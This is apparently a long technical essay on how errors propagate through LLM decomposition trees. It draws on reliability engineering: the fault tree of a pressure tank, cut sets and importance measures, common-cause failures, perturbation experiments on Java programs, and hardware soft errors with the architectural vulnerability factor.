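OOLONG questions are often only about which of two categories is more common, so errors that shift both totals may not change the answer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which the model Qwen3-Coder had to sort 3,182 questions. Its final count covered only about the first 1,000, but it still gave the right answer.

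An agent can also read a text very poorly and still answer correctly. In one of the 2026 experiments, the coding agent Pi asked sub-agents how many lines of a 795-line file belonged to each of two categories. They replied 12 and 1, which can hardly have been right, but by luck the comparison was still correct, so the errors were inconsequential. Given a file eight times as long, Pi made the same requests and got 12 and 1 again, and this time the comparison was wrong.

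In OOLONG-Pairs, one wrong label can affect many pairs in the answer. Qwen3-Coder found 131 qualifying users in one run, which makes 8,515 pairs. A wrong label that excluded one of these users would remove 130 pairs, and missing a tenth of the users would lose about 19% of the pairs. Pi once obtained labels for only 103 of 787 lines and listed two of the 980 correct pairs. It listed no wrong pairs, but its F1 score was 0.004.

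Even so, the number of model calls does not have to grow with the square of the length, because the model labels each line once and code then forms the pairs. This may be part of why the recursive system scored so far above GPT-5 alone, which had to write out every pair itself.

### When depth matters

The depth of the tree determines how many nodes can lose a single fact. With 1,000 passages and ten children per node, the path from the fact's passage to the root has four nodes. If each node has a 1% chance of missing it, the fact reaches the final answer 96% of the time. With two children per node, the path has 11 nodes and the figure falls to 90%. If all the leaves report directly to the root, the path has two nodes and the figure is 98%, although a root that reads 1,000 replies may miss more than one that reads ten.

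Changing the tree's depth doesn't reduce false reports from the leaves, because the number of leaves stays the same. Larger leaves might help. If each leaf call reads ten passages, there are only 100 leaves, and the allowed false-report rate rises to about 0.1% per call. This helps if a call that reads ten times as much text makes fewer than ten times as many false reports.

When every passage matters, a chain of 1,111 nodes and a tree of 1,111 nodes are equally reliable at the same error rate per node. Depth then matters only because a deeper tree has more merging nodes for the same number of leaves. A tree with ten children per node has 11% as many merging nodes as leaves, and one with two children per node has nearly as many merging nodes as leaves.

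Some questions require several lookups in sequence because each depends on the last. GraphWalks, another task in the 2026 experiments, gives the model a long list of links between points and asks which points are a certain number of steps from a starting point. In one example, Pi needed four searches to follow four links through a file of 4,392 lines, and four again when the file had 69,912 lines. Each search depended on the one before, so all four were on the critical path, and the longer file did not lengthen that path.

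Greater recursion depth can also change the error rate of each node. GPT-5's F1 score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 at depth 1 to 76 at depth 3, although that benchmark has only 20 tasks. The two-point gain on OOLONG amounts to one task in 50. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2 and 32 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the losses to syntax errors in the model's code. At depth 1 only the root model writes code, but at greater depths the calls below it do too, and a failure there can spoil the reply. Syntax errors can't fully explain the effect of depth, however, because Qwen3-Coder improved on BrowseComp-Plus, from 45% to 68%.

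The root is on the critical path for every question. In one OOLONG-Pairs run at depth 1, Qwen3-Coder built a full list of pairs in a variable and then failed to return it. It repeated the work several times and finally wrote a different, wrong answer. This failure at the root was fatal regardless of how well the leaves had done.

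## The fault tree of a pressure tank: single failures and combinations

A mistake in the step that writes the final answer can ruin a whole tree, while a mistake in one of several redundant searches usually can't. Safety engineers sort machine failures in a similar way using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works down through the possible causes to the failures of individual parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taught the method to its staff since 1975, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) turned the course into the *Fault Tree Handbook*. One of its worked examples is a tank that bursts if a pump runs for too long.

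The pump takes 60 seconds to bring the tank up to pressure. Its motor gets power through relay K2, a switch that stays closed as long as current flows through its coil. That current passes through a pressure switch. When the tank reaches full pressure, the pressure switch opens and cuts the current to the coil, so K2 opens and the pump stops. An outlet valve then drains the tank, and the cycle starts again.

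To start the system, an operator briefly presses a button. This closes another relay, K1, which keeps itself closed and supplies current to the pressure switch. As a backup in case the pressure switch sticks, a timer cuts the current to K1's coil after 60 seconds of continuous pumping, which shuts down the whole system. The tank has no relief valve.

### From the accident down to the parts

The top event of the tree is the accident being analyzed, here a rupture of the tank after pumping has started. The analyst lists its possible immediate causes, then the possible causes of each of those, and stops at failures of single parts. A gate joins the causes of each fault. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

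| Fault | Gate | Immediate causes |
|---|---|---|
| The tank ruptures | OR | The tank gives way at normal pressure; the pump runs for more than 60 seconds |
| The pump runs for more than 60 seconds | OR | K2 sticks closed; current keeps reaching K2's coil |
| Current keeps reaching K2's coil | AND | The pressure switch sticks closed; power still reaches the pressure switch |
| Power still reaches the pressure switch | OR | The start button sticks; K1 sticks closed; the timer fails to open |

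Fault-tree gates describe failure, whereas the earlier AND-type and OR-type combinations describe success, so the names swap. A parent that needs all of its subanswers is an OR gate, because any wrong subanswer makes it fail. Three redundant searches form an AND gate, because the parent fails only if all three do.

### Minimal cut sets

To find the combinations of failures that cause the accident, the analyst replaces each intermediate fault with its causes, starting from the top. The tank ruptures if the tank itself is faulty, or K2 sticks, or the pressure switch sticks together with the button, K1 or the timer. That gives five minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that together cause the top event:

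- the tank
- K2
- the pressure switch and the start button
- the pressure switch and K1
- the pressure switch and the timer

A set with only one member is a single point of failure. The tank system has two of them.

If the same part appears in several branches of a tree, the substitution also produces sets that are larger than necessary. The handbook gives the example of two pumps, either of which can supply a reactor with water through a shared valve. One way of drawing the tree gives combinations such as "the valve and pump 1". The analyst deletes these because failure of the valve alone is enough to cut off the water. This leaves two minimal cut sets: the valve, and the two pumps together.

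The same information fits into one formula, the structure function. Let each part have the value 1 if it has failed and 0 if it works, and write T for the tank, P for the pressure switch, B for the button and M for the timer. Then

φ = 1 − (1 − T)(1 − K2)(1 − P·[1 − (1 − B)(1 − K1)(1 − M)])

is 1 if the tank ruptures and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the top event is the average value of φ over the random failures of the parts.

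### How likely each combination is

If failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' failure probabilities. The handbook assumes failure probabilities of 30 in a million for K2, 5 in a million for the tank, and 100 in a million each for the pressure switch and the timer. The probability that the switch and the timer both fail is therefore only 0.01 in a million. All three pairs together contribute 0.016 in a million.

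Adding the probabilities of the five cut sets gives a top-event probability of about 35 in a million. (The handbook prints 34, but its terms add up to 35.) This sum slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together. Vesely and colleagues put the error at under 10% as long as the total probability is below 0.1.

The approximation can fail badly for language models, which often make far more errors than relays do. If a tree has five nodes that must all be right, and each is wrong 30% of the time, the sum is 150%, while the true probability of failure is 83% if the errors are independent. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an update of the handbook for NASA, describes a method that divides the possible failures into paths that cannot occur together, so adding their probabilities gives the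 exact total.

### Importance measures and criticality

K2 accounts for 86% of the risk, and the tank itself for almost all of the rest. A part's share of the risk is its Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the cut sets that contain the part, divided by the probability of the top event. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo lecture course, instead define Birnbaum importance as the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the other parts are in a state where the system works if this part works and fails if it fails. It equals the probability of the top event when the part has certainly failed, minus the probability of the top event when the part certainly works.

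| Part | Failures per million | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 30 | about 1 | 86% |
| Tank | 5 | about 1 | 14% |
| Pressure switch | 100 | 0.00016 | 0.05% |
| Timer | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| K1 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Start button | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The pressure switch and the timer fail more often than any other part, but they hardly affect the total risk. K2 and K1 are equally likely to fail, but K2 contributes about 10,000 times as much risk.

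Criticality assumes that only the node in question errs. The structure function φ equals 1 when K2 or the tank fails alone and 0 when any other part does. K2 and the tank therefore have a criticality of 1, the other four parts have a criticality of 0, and the effective node count is 2 rather than 6. Birnbaum importance is calculated the same way, except that the other parts fail at their usual rates, so it also accounts for pairs of failures. The two measures get closer as failures become rarer.

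The timer also corresponds to r in the formula c = s(1 − r), because it is a later step that catches an earlier error. A stuck pressure switch would always rupture the tank if nothing intervened, so s = 1. The timer circuit prevents the rupture in all but 160 cases in a million. If we count those cases as missed repairs, c is 0.00016, the same as the Birnbaum importance of the pressure switch.

Vesely and colleagues trust their failure rates only to within an order of magnitude, but that is precise enough to rank the parts. If K2 failed only a third as often as they assume, it would still account for two thirds of the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report a similar pattern in many past analyses, where fewer than 20% of the basic failures contributed more than 90% of the probability of the top event.

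### Where to add a safeguard

The obvious improvement is to replace K2 with two relays. The handbook recommends putting them in parallel, but their contacts would have to be in series so that either relay could cut the power to the motor. If the two relays fail independently, K2's contribution almost disappears, and the top-event probability falls from 35 to 5 in a million.

Vesely and colleagues consider the lack of a relief valve a more serious design error. The timer measures how long the circuit has been on, which only indirectly indicates the pressure in the tank. They suggest adding a relief valve and removing the timer. If the valve fails to open 1% of the time, a stuck K2 combined with a failed valve contributes 0.3 in a million, and a stuck pressure switch combined with a failed valve contributes 1 in a million. Adding the 5 in a million from the tank itself gives 6.3 in a million,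 less than a fifth of the original figure, even without the timer.

The relief valve is so effective because it works no matter why the pressure is too high. From this example, the handbook draws the general rule that AND gates should be as close to the top of the tree as possible. For a decomposition tree, this means checking the root answer, since that check can catch errors from anywhere below.

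### One combining step and three voters

Suppose a decomposition tree has one subquestion and one combining step. Three calls to a language model answer the subquestion, and code takes the majority answer. In the combining step, a fourth call uses that answer to produce the root answer. Each call is wrong with probability e = 1%, independently of the others. Assume the worst case, in which any two wrong votes agree and any error in the combining call is fatal.

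The minimal cut sets are the combining call and the three possible pairs of voters. A University of Nottingham lecture gives the same three pairs for an alarm that needs two of its three sensors to detect a hazard. The probability that the root answer is wrong is therefore about

e + 3e² = 1% + 0.03% = 1.03%.

The combining call accounts for 97% of this. A voter's error matters only if exactly one of the other two voters is also wrong, which happens about 2% of the time, so its Birnbaum importance is about 0.02.

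Adding more voters would barely help. With five, three would have to be wrong at once, which has a probability of about 0.001%, but the root answer would still be wrong 1% of the time. Spending the two extra calls on the combining step instead, and taking a majority there too, would reduce the root's error rate to about 0.06%, a 17-fold improvement. Alternatively, a check on the root answer that caught 90% of errors and never raised a false alarm would reduce the rate to about 0.1%. A check on the subanswer could remove at most 0.03 percentage points.

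### Failures with a shared cause

All of these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples of common-cause failures, in which one cause made several parts fail together, such as undetected flaws in main engines, valves that maintenance left in the wrong position, and check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards.

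Their numerical example has three redundant components, each of which fails with a probability of one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times as high. Even if only 0.1% of failures are shared, the chance is 1,000 times as high as under independence.

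The same thing can happen to the three voters. Suppose each is still wrong 1% of the time, but 10% of its errors have a cause that makes all three wrong at once, such as a misprint in a passage they all read. Shared errors then occur 0.1% of the time. Each voter errs independently the other 0.9% of the time, which makes the majority wrong about 0.024% of the time. In total, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, about four times the 0.03% it would be if all errors were independent, and shared errors cause most of these failures.

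In general, if a fraction β of errors is shared, the majority fails with a probability of about

βe + 3(1 − β)²e².

With e at 1%, the shared term is larger whenever β is above about 3%. As in Towers of Hanoi, extra votes don't reduce it, and samples from a single model can share far more than 10% of their errors. Shared errors also make voting on the combining step less useful. If 10% of the errors there are also shared, the second vote reduces the failure rate of the whole tree from 1.12% to 0.25%, a factor of 4.5 instead of 17.

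Birnbaum importance also assumes that parts fail independently, and Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that his definition of it can't be used with common-cause failures. But the tree can include the shared cause as a separate event, which restores independence among the remaining events. In the voting example, "an error that affects all three voters" becomes a cut set with one member and a Birnbaum importance of about 1, so a part of the tree that looked redundant has a single point of failure.

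The 1981 handbook mostly deals with shared causes after the analyst has found the cut sets. The analyst labels each part with properties such as its manufacturer, location and maintenance, then looks for cut sets whose members all share a label. For a tree of model calls, the labels could be the model, the prompt wording and the source text. In the handbook's three-motor example, one cut set consists of a stuck relay and three failed timers. If the timers are identical, one defect could disable all of them, so Vesely and colleagues treat the set of four failures as essentially a set of two.

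By 2002, NASA's handbook recommended, as a general rule, including common causes in the tree from the start for any group of identical active parts (such as pumps and motor-operated valves, but not pipes). If the top event is sensitive to the assumed fraction of failures that share a cause, the analyst should estimate that fraction more carefully.

Space Shuttle data show how much the shared fraction can matter. The handbook's sample includes a burst disk, a thin seal that should break under excess pressure, in each of three auxiliary power units. All three disks have the same part number and the same estimated probability of failing to burst, about 26 in a million. If they failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be about 2 in 100 trillion. If 1% of failures were shared, that probability would be about one in four million, roughly 15 million times as high. The estimate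 for a single disk is also uncertain, with a 90% range of about 0.4 to 100 in a million, but this matters less than the assumption that the failures are independent.

### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree includes only the failures that someone thought of and considered realistic. According to the handbook, the most common mistake among students who analyse the tank is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which leaves out K2. Their trees would put the risk at 5 in a million, a seventh of the handbook's figure, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission. Even the handbook's calculation leaves out faults in the pipes and wiring. A more detailed tree has a third single point of failure, in which the tank ruptures because some condition other than pumping time is outside its limits. If that had a probability of 100 in a million, the total risk would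 be almost four times as high.

Each event in a standard fault tree either happens or doesn't, so the tree can't represent an answer that is acceptable but worse than it should be. An analyst can draw a separate tree for each outcome of interest, and these trees can look very different. In the NASA handbook's example, water has to pass through two valves in a row. A fault in the source or in either valve is enough to cause the top event "no water arrives", but all three must fail together to cause the top event "water arrives when it shouldn't".

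A decomposition tree can have the same asymmetry. Suppose the root answer is yes exactly when all three subanswers are yes, and each subanswer is wrong 1% of the time, independently. If the correct subanswers are all yes, the root answer is wrong about 3% of the time, because one error is enough. If they are all no, it is wrong one time in a million. A single failure rate for the tree would hide this difference.

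A fault tree includes repairs by later steps only if the analyst lists them, as with the timer. NASA's handbook allows for events such as an astronaut failing to notice and fix a fault. It also warns that people responding to an emergency may take actions that make things worse, but says analysts generally leave such actions out because there are too many possibilities and their probabilities are hard to estimate. A model that tries to repair an answer can likewise damage a part that was right. If researchers have measured how often this happens, the tree can include it as one event, but it won't show which part of the answer the repair will damage.

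Fault trees also leave out combinations of failures that happen to cancel out. Under the "No Miracles" rule in both handbooks, the analyst must not assume that an unexpected failure elsewhere will stop a fault from spreading. This is sensible for a reactor, but it can overstate how often a decomposition tree fails. In the gravel example, a surveyor who doubles the area of the car park makes the root answer wrong. If someone else also halves the depth, the calculated need returns to the correct 8 tonnes and the root answer is right. A fault tree that lists the doubled area as a single point of failure would still count this run as a failure.

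## Perturbing running programs: why most small errors left the output correct

An analyst who draws a fault tree has to work out which failures cause the accident, and can get this wrong. With a short computer program, researchers can test which errors matter by changing one value while the program runs and checking the output. Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Attraction*, did this at every possible point in ten Java programs. Of 2,917,701 runs with one changed value, 67.76% still gave a correct output.

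This is far more than the all-or-nothing model suggests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra also taught that changing even a single bit in software can have drastic consequences. The experiment located some points in these programs where that is true.

### One change per run

The programs have 42 to 568 lines of code, and Danglot and colleagues chose ones whose outputs they could check completely. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain exactly the input numbers. For an encryption program, decrypting the output must return the original text.

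They wrapped every whole-number expression in a function that normally returns the value unchanged but can add one to it. They first ran the program normally to count how often it evaluated each expression. If it evaluated an expression 50 times, they ran the program 50 more times on the same input, adding one at a different evaluation each time. A second experiment did the same with true/false values, flipping one per run. Each altered run contained exactly one error, and all later steps worked properly on whatever they received, so the share of wrong outputs is the expression's criticality for that kind of error.

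A toy program from the study shows how an error can leave the output unchanged. It counts down from a starting number to 1, divides each number by four, drops the remainder, and merges the results with a bitwise OR, which keeps every binary digit that is 1 in any of them. Starting from 8, the results are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which merge to 3. If the program divides 8 instead of 7 at the second step, it gets 2 instead of 1, but the 6 at the next step still gives 1, so the output is still 3.

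For starting numbers below 100, only 5 of the 4,950 possible changes gave a wrong result. All five were at the first step, with starting numbers 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. Each is one less than a power of two, so adding one produces a binary digit that no other number in the countdown has, and an OR never removes it.

### Quicksort, point by point

Quicksort picks one element of a list as the pivot, swaps elements until the smaller ones are on the left and the larger ones on the right, and then sorts each part in the same way. Danglot and colleagues ran it on 20 random lists of 100 numbers, and in each run they added one, a single time, to the value of one whole-number expression. The program has 41 such expressions, and 77% of the 151,444 altered runs sorted the list correctly.

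The expressions varied widely around this average. At 19 of the 41, adding one never did any harm. At three it was always fatal. Two of these three always produced a wrong list and never a crash, probably because the change added one to a number that the program was moving. The rest of the program can put numbers in order, but it can't restore the original number. At the other 19 expressions, between 2% and 99% of runs were correct.

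Nine expressions account for 76% of the failures but only 21% of the runs. The program evaluates all nine equally often, so they probably all belong to the step that swaps two elements. Only 564 of the 33,919 failed runs crashed. The others silently returned a wrong list, so a system that retries only after a crash would have missed over 98% of the failures.

Sorting one list takes about 7,600 evaluations of these expressions. If an error is equally likely at each, the effective node count is about 1,700, so the program can tolerate an error rate 4.5 times as high as the all-or-nothing model allows.

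Quicksort also has six true/false expressions, each of which controls a loop or a choice between two paths. Flipping one of them once per run left the output correct in 47% of 31,581 runs. The share ranged from 15% for a condition in one of the inner loops to 99.9% for the condition of the main loop.

### Ten programs

| Program | Task | Correct after adding one | Correct after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
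| canny | Finds edges in an image | 94% | 72% |
| laguerre | Solves polynomial equations | 90% | 84% |
| lcs | Finds the longest sequence that two strings share | 89% | 55% |
| quicksort | Sorts numbers | 77% | 47% |
| zip | Compresses text | 76% | 0.8% |
| sudoku | Solves sudoku puzzles | 68% | 53% |
| rsa | Encrypts with a public key | 54% | 50% |
| linreg | Fits a linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
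| rc4 | Encrypts with a shared key | 38% | 8% |
| md5 | Computes a text's fingerprint (hash) | 29% | 1% |

The "total" rows in the study's tables give 66% for adding one and 37% for flips. These are unweighted means over the ten programs, so rsa, with 2,576 add-one runs, counts as much as canny, with 616,161. Weighting every run equally gives about 71% and 47%. Both pairs of figures depend on which programs the researchers chose, so they don't describe software in general.

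Even high robustness raises the allowed error rate per evaluation by only a limited factor. In canny, where 6% of the add-one errors are fatal, the allowed rate is about 17 times what it would be if every error were fatal. In md5, it is only 1.4 times as high.

### How a program absorbs an error

Danglot and colleagues examined the most robust whole-number expression and the most robust true/false expression in each program and found seven reasons why outputs stayed correct.

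Sometimes the changed value is as good as the original. Quicksort normally takes the middle element as its pivot, but any pivot leads to a sorted list, so changing its position never made the output wrong. The researchers call this natural randomization. A program can also have several valid paths to the same result. The solver laguerre has two ways of testing whether a number is a root, and it usually still gave a correct answer when a flip sent it to the wrong test.

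In other cases, later computation repairs the damage, which the researchers call a fixed point effect. If quicksort's main loop stops too early, the program still finishes the job when it sorts the remaining parts. Laguerre repeatedly improves an estimate until it satisfies the equation, so a wrong coefficient usually just means more rounds. In decomposition tree terms, laguerre's error is recoverable because the program tests its answer before accepting it. In rare cases, the wrong value passed the test and the program stopped with a wrong answer.

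Coleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection*, measured the cost of such repairs in GAMESS, a quantum chemistry program that refines an estimate of a molecule's electron distribution until it stops changing. If each iteration shrinks the remaining error to a fraction ρ of its size, an error twice as large needs

ln 2 / ln(1/ρ)

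more iterations to fade. For two molecules with ρ at 0.39 and 0.63, the formula predicts 0.74 and 1.49 extra iterations per doubling, and the experiments gave 0.82 and 1.50.

Faster methods can lose this ability to recover. When Coleman and colleagues made a large one-off change to the table of electron orbitals for methanol, the plain iteration returned to the right solution in all 70 runs. The accelerated method that GAMESS normally uses ended with a wrong energy in 29 of 30 runs, apparently because it moved efficiently from the damaged table to a different solution.

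Other errors left the output correct because they only gave the program more space than it needed. The decompression part of zip starts with a table of 256 characters. If the program sets the table's size to 257, the extra entry stays empty. With a size of 255, however, six tests failed because their text contained ÿ, the last character in the table. Likewise, the sudoku solver could work with an extra row in its grid but always failed with one row too few. An oversized table wastes memory, so the error would be quality-lowering if memory mattered.

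An error can also make the problem easier. When a flip made the sudoku solver overlook one of the numbers already in the grid, it still found the right answer 99.67% of the time, because the remaining numbers usually determined the solution.

Rounding and averaging can remove small errors. md5 calculates how many blocks of text to process by adding 8 to the length, dividing by 64 and dropping the remainder. For a text of 100 characters, adding one changes 108/64 to 109/64, but both round down to 1. Canny averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels, so making one pixel slightly brighter doesn't move any edges. The comparison with 12 tonnes in the gravel question worked in the same way.

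The seventh reason is an artefact of the test inputs. In canny, flipping the condition that limits the strength of very sharp edges did no harm on the five test images, but did when the researchers tried more. They warn that cases like this may make all their percentages too high.

### Wrong values and wrong decisions

Every program in the table did worse after a flip than after adding one to a number. A changed number often remains usable, but a flip makes the program skip a block of work, repeat it or take the wrong path. In zip, the loop that fills the character table needs all 256 rounds. A flip that stopped it early left characters out, which usually ruined the text.

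In a decomposition tree, a wrong subanswer corresponds to a changed number, and a wrong choice of subquestions corresponds to a flip. The gravel calculation could still give the right answer with some wrong areas, but not without the question about depth.

Whether a wrong decision does harm depends on whether it leads to too much work or too little, and on what follows. Quicksort recovers when its main loop stops early, but can fail if the loop runs once too often. The loop that fills zip's table can fail if it stops early, but an extra round only adds a useless entry. Similarly, an unnecessary subquestion usually only wastes time, while a missing one is fatal unless a later step includes it.

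Wang, Fertig and Patel (2003) had already found that when they forced programs down the wrong path at a branch, the programs still behaved correctly for about 40% of the branches. Examples included loop iterations that had no effect and compound conditions in which one part already determined the result.

The comparison between adding one and flipping is not quite fair, since adding one is the smallest possible change to a whole number, while a flip is the only possible change to a true/false value. Larger changes to numbers did somewhat more harm. In the example that Danglot and colleagues give, 77% of runs stayed correct when one was added to a value, and 63% when the value was set to zero. Since 63% is still well above the 47% for flips, the size of the change probably explains only part of the gap. The two kinds of error also overlap, because adding one to a loop counter can flip the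 true/false test that ends the loop.

### Why a sort has slack and a hash has almost none

A list of 100 different numbers can be in any of 100! orders, and quicksort turns all of them into the same output. If an error leaves the numbers in an unexpected order halfway through, the program can therefore still sort them.

The md5 hash is designed so that changing even one letter of a text completely changes the result. Most of the program's steps mix the text into a 128-bit internal state. For a given text, each of these steps is reversible, so two different states stay different. An error in the state therefore persists until the end of the block, and the chance that a later block removes it is negligible.

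*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains absorbed errors using a ratio that the software researchers Voas and Miller proposed, the number of possible inputs to a step divided by the number of possible outputs. If the ratio is 1, the step loses no information and an error passes through. The higher the ratio, the more likely an error is to disappear. This fits the individual steps of md5 but not the whole program, which turns an unlimited number of texts into 128 bits yet rarely absorbs an error. It also matters which inputs lead to the same output. Quicksort gives the same output for lists that differ only in order, and most of its errors change the order. Texts with the same md5 hash have no useful relation to each other, so a slightly wrong text will almost never produce the right hash.

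The few flips that left md5's output correct were outside the mixing steps, in a loop that writes the length of the text, in bits, as eight bytes. The test texts had 100 characters, or 800 bits, which fits in two bytes, so the other six are zero whether or not the loop writes them. The program checks the loop's condition nine times. A flip at either of the first two checks loses part of the length, and a flip at the last check adds a ninth byte, but a flip at any of the other six doesn't change the output. Two thirds of the flips in this loop therefore left the hash correct, and these 120 runs were the only correct ones among md5's 12,580. With a text of 10,000 characters, whose length needs three bytes, cutting the loop short did ruin the hash.

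### Errors far from the output

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, repeated the add-one experiment on tree-shaped programs. Each node adds, subtracts, multiplies or looks up an earlier result, and passes one number to its parent. An evolutionary algorithm had bred ten of these trees, with between 771 and 131,159 nodes, to produce the Fibonacci sequence. Langdon also replaced values with random numbers, and 99.7% of 9.7 million of these changes left the output the same. The size of the change hardly mattered, because the errors mostly disappeared when a parent multiplied them by zero or when a lookup returned its default value with or without the error.

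The chance that an error was still present fell by 18% to 28% with each level it had to pass. The largest tree had 170 times as many nodes as the smallest, but adding one changed at least one of the 20 test outputs at only about three times as many nodes (roughly 170 compared with 60).

The 99.7% figure is a poor guide to other trees because the trees tested were long and thin and, after growing for 1,000 generations without a size limit, contained a lot of useless code. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level. If errors fade by 22% per level, each level adds about 1.56 times as much to the effective node count as the level above it, for a total of about 3,400 in a tree of 131,071 nodes. Fading still makes the effective count much smaller than the actual count, but it no longer stops the effective count from growing with the tree.

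### Repeated errors and real bugs

Each run had only one change, so the experiments can't show what several errors do together, including the pairs of errors that a fault tree would list as cut sets. At an error rate of one in 1,000, quicksort would make seven or eight errors per list.

These experiments also can't show what happens when the same error keeps occurring. A quicksort whose main loop stops early once can still finish, but if the loop stopped immediately every time, the program would never move a number. In GAMESS, Coleman and colleagues found that a one-off change to the matrix from which the program calculates the orbitals only added iterations, but the same kind of change in every iteration left a permanent error proportional to the size of the change. Storing that matrix at very low precision was worse, because rounding hid the differences between successive estimates and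 the program stopped seven iterations early. The energy was wrong by about 46 kilocalories per mole, and the program reported nothing unusual. If a language model misreads a term in the same way at every node, that is more like these repeated errors than a one-off error.

Permanent changes to the code are often harmless too. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that 36.8% of program variants with one piece of code copied, deleted or swapped still passed all their tests. But these tests were weaker than the complete checks in Danglot and colleagues' study, so some of the variants may have been wrong on untested inputs.

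A faulty program can also pass a test because the error had no effect on that input. To separate the two explanations, *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) compared ten deliberately faulty versions of some software with the original, step by step. The tests caught five. Two others had a wrong internal state that never reached the output, and three behaved exactly like the original on every test input. One of these three ignored case in identifiers, but no test used identifiers that differed only in case.

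Errors caused by real bugs seem to disappear much less often than injected errors. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compared buggy and repaired versions of Java methods, the small units that make up a program. Of 258,372 runs, 54% gave a visibly wrong result. In the other 46%, the bug didn't affect the internal state at all. No run produced a wrong state that then disappeared before the method finished. Wrong states did disappear this way in just under 4% of runs with artificial bugs. They also disappeared in 11% of runs of a whole compiler with real bugs, where errors have more steps in which to fade, but four bugs caused all 60 of those cases, and one of them caused 41.

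Part of the reason is where the bugs were. In 35% of the repaired methods, the repair changed the returned value directly or added a missing early exit, so little or no later computation could absorb the error. Selection may also matter, since programmers are more likely to find and record bugs that affect the output. Danglot and colleagues injected errors throughout the programs, including in table sizes and loop counters that could be slightly off without affecting the output. If language models mostly make mistakes at the nodes that decide the answer, injecting errors evenly across a decomposition tree will likewise make the tree look more robust than it is.

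## Bit flips in computer hardware: masked, detected and silent errors

Real bugs tend to occur where they do harm, but one kind of hardware error strikes all parts of a chip almost evenly. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from a chip's packaging can release enough charge in the silicon to flip a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a soft error because it does no permanent damage, and the chip stores the next value written to the same place correctly. In Denver, about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, these neutrons are three to five times as common as at the coast.

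A processor's values and instructions correspond to the nodes of a decomposition tree, and the program's output corresponds to the root answer. Most bit flips do not affect the output.

### One flipped bit on its way up

A processor contains gates, which combine signals, and latches and memory cells, which store the results. A particle that hits a gate causes a short pulse, which does harm only if a latch stores it. The gate's other input may already decide the result, as a 0 does in an AND gate (logical masking). The pulse may fade as it passes through several gates (electrical masking), or it may arrive when the latch isn't recording (timing masking). A direct hit on a latch can also be harmless, because new data may overwrite the flipped bit. If the latch spends half its time taking in new data, half of all flips will be overwritten immediately.

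A wrong bit that reaches storage affects the output only if it is used. The processor may overwrite it first, or never read it again. Processors also predict which way a program will branch and start work on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction is wrong, they discard that work, along with any errors in it. A flip in the branch predictor can only cause a wrong prediction, which slows the program but leaves the output correct. A flip in the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is almost certain to ruin the result.

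The program can mask errors as well. Some instructions compute results that nothing later uses. Others give the same result even if part of their input changes. For example, a bitwise OR of any byte with 11111111 gives 11111111. An algorithm may also produce the correct output despite a wrong value, as quicksort did when its pivot moved.

Hardware can also check for bit flips. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so it reveals a single flip but not its location. An error-correcting code uses several extra bits to locate a single flip and reverse it. With these checks, a flip can have four outcomes.

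| Outcome | What happens | In a decomposition tree |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output is the same as without the flip | Inconsequential |
| Detected and corrected | The hardware restores the bit and carries on | Recoverable |
| Detected but not correctable | The program or the whole machine stops | No root answer, though a rerun will usually give one |
| Silent data corruption | The program delivers a wrong result without warning | Fatal, or quality-lowering if the result is still usable |

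Designers treat a silent error as far worse than a crash. For its Power4 systems, IBM set a target of one silent error every 1,000 years, but accepted one detected error that crashed the system every 25 years.

### The architectural vulnerability factor

The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a part of a processor is the probability that a flip in it causes a visible error in the program's output. For a single storage cell without protection, it is the share of the time during which the cell holds a bit that the output depends on. For a larger structure, it is

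AVF = average number of bits that matter / total number of bits.

This is s from the criticality formula, averaged over every bit and every moment. Without detection or repair, it is also the average criticality.

In 2003, researchers at Intel and the University of Michigan published a way to calculate the factor and applied it to a simulated processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2. They ran 26 standard test programs for 100 million instructions each and tracked whether each instruction could affect the output. About 45% could. Another 26% were fillers that only align the code, about 20% produced results that no useful instruction read, and most of the rest depended on conditions that turned out false.

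The instruction queue, where instructions wait to run, has 64 entries of about 100 bits each. On average, a cell was empty 30% of the time, held a bit that didn't matter 42% of the time, and held a bit that mattered 28% of the time. The queue's average AVF is therefore 28%, with a range from 14% to 47% across programs. The execution units, which do the calculating, had an AVF of 11%, which fell to 9% after the researchers allowed for logical masking and for wires that carried no data. The execution units have a lower AVF because instructions spend longer waiting in the queue than running, some run more than once with only the last pass counting, and the units for fractional numbers sit mostly idle while a program handles whole numbers.

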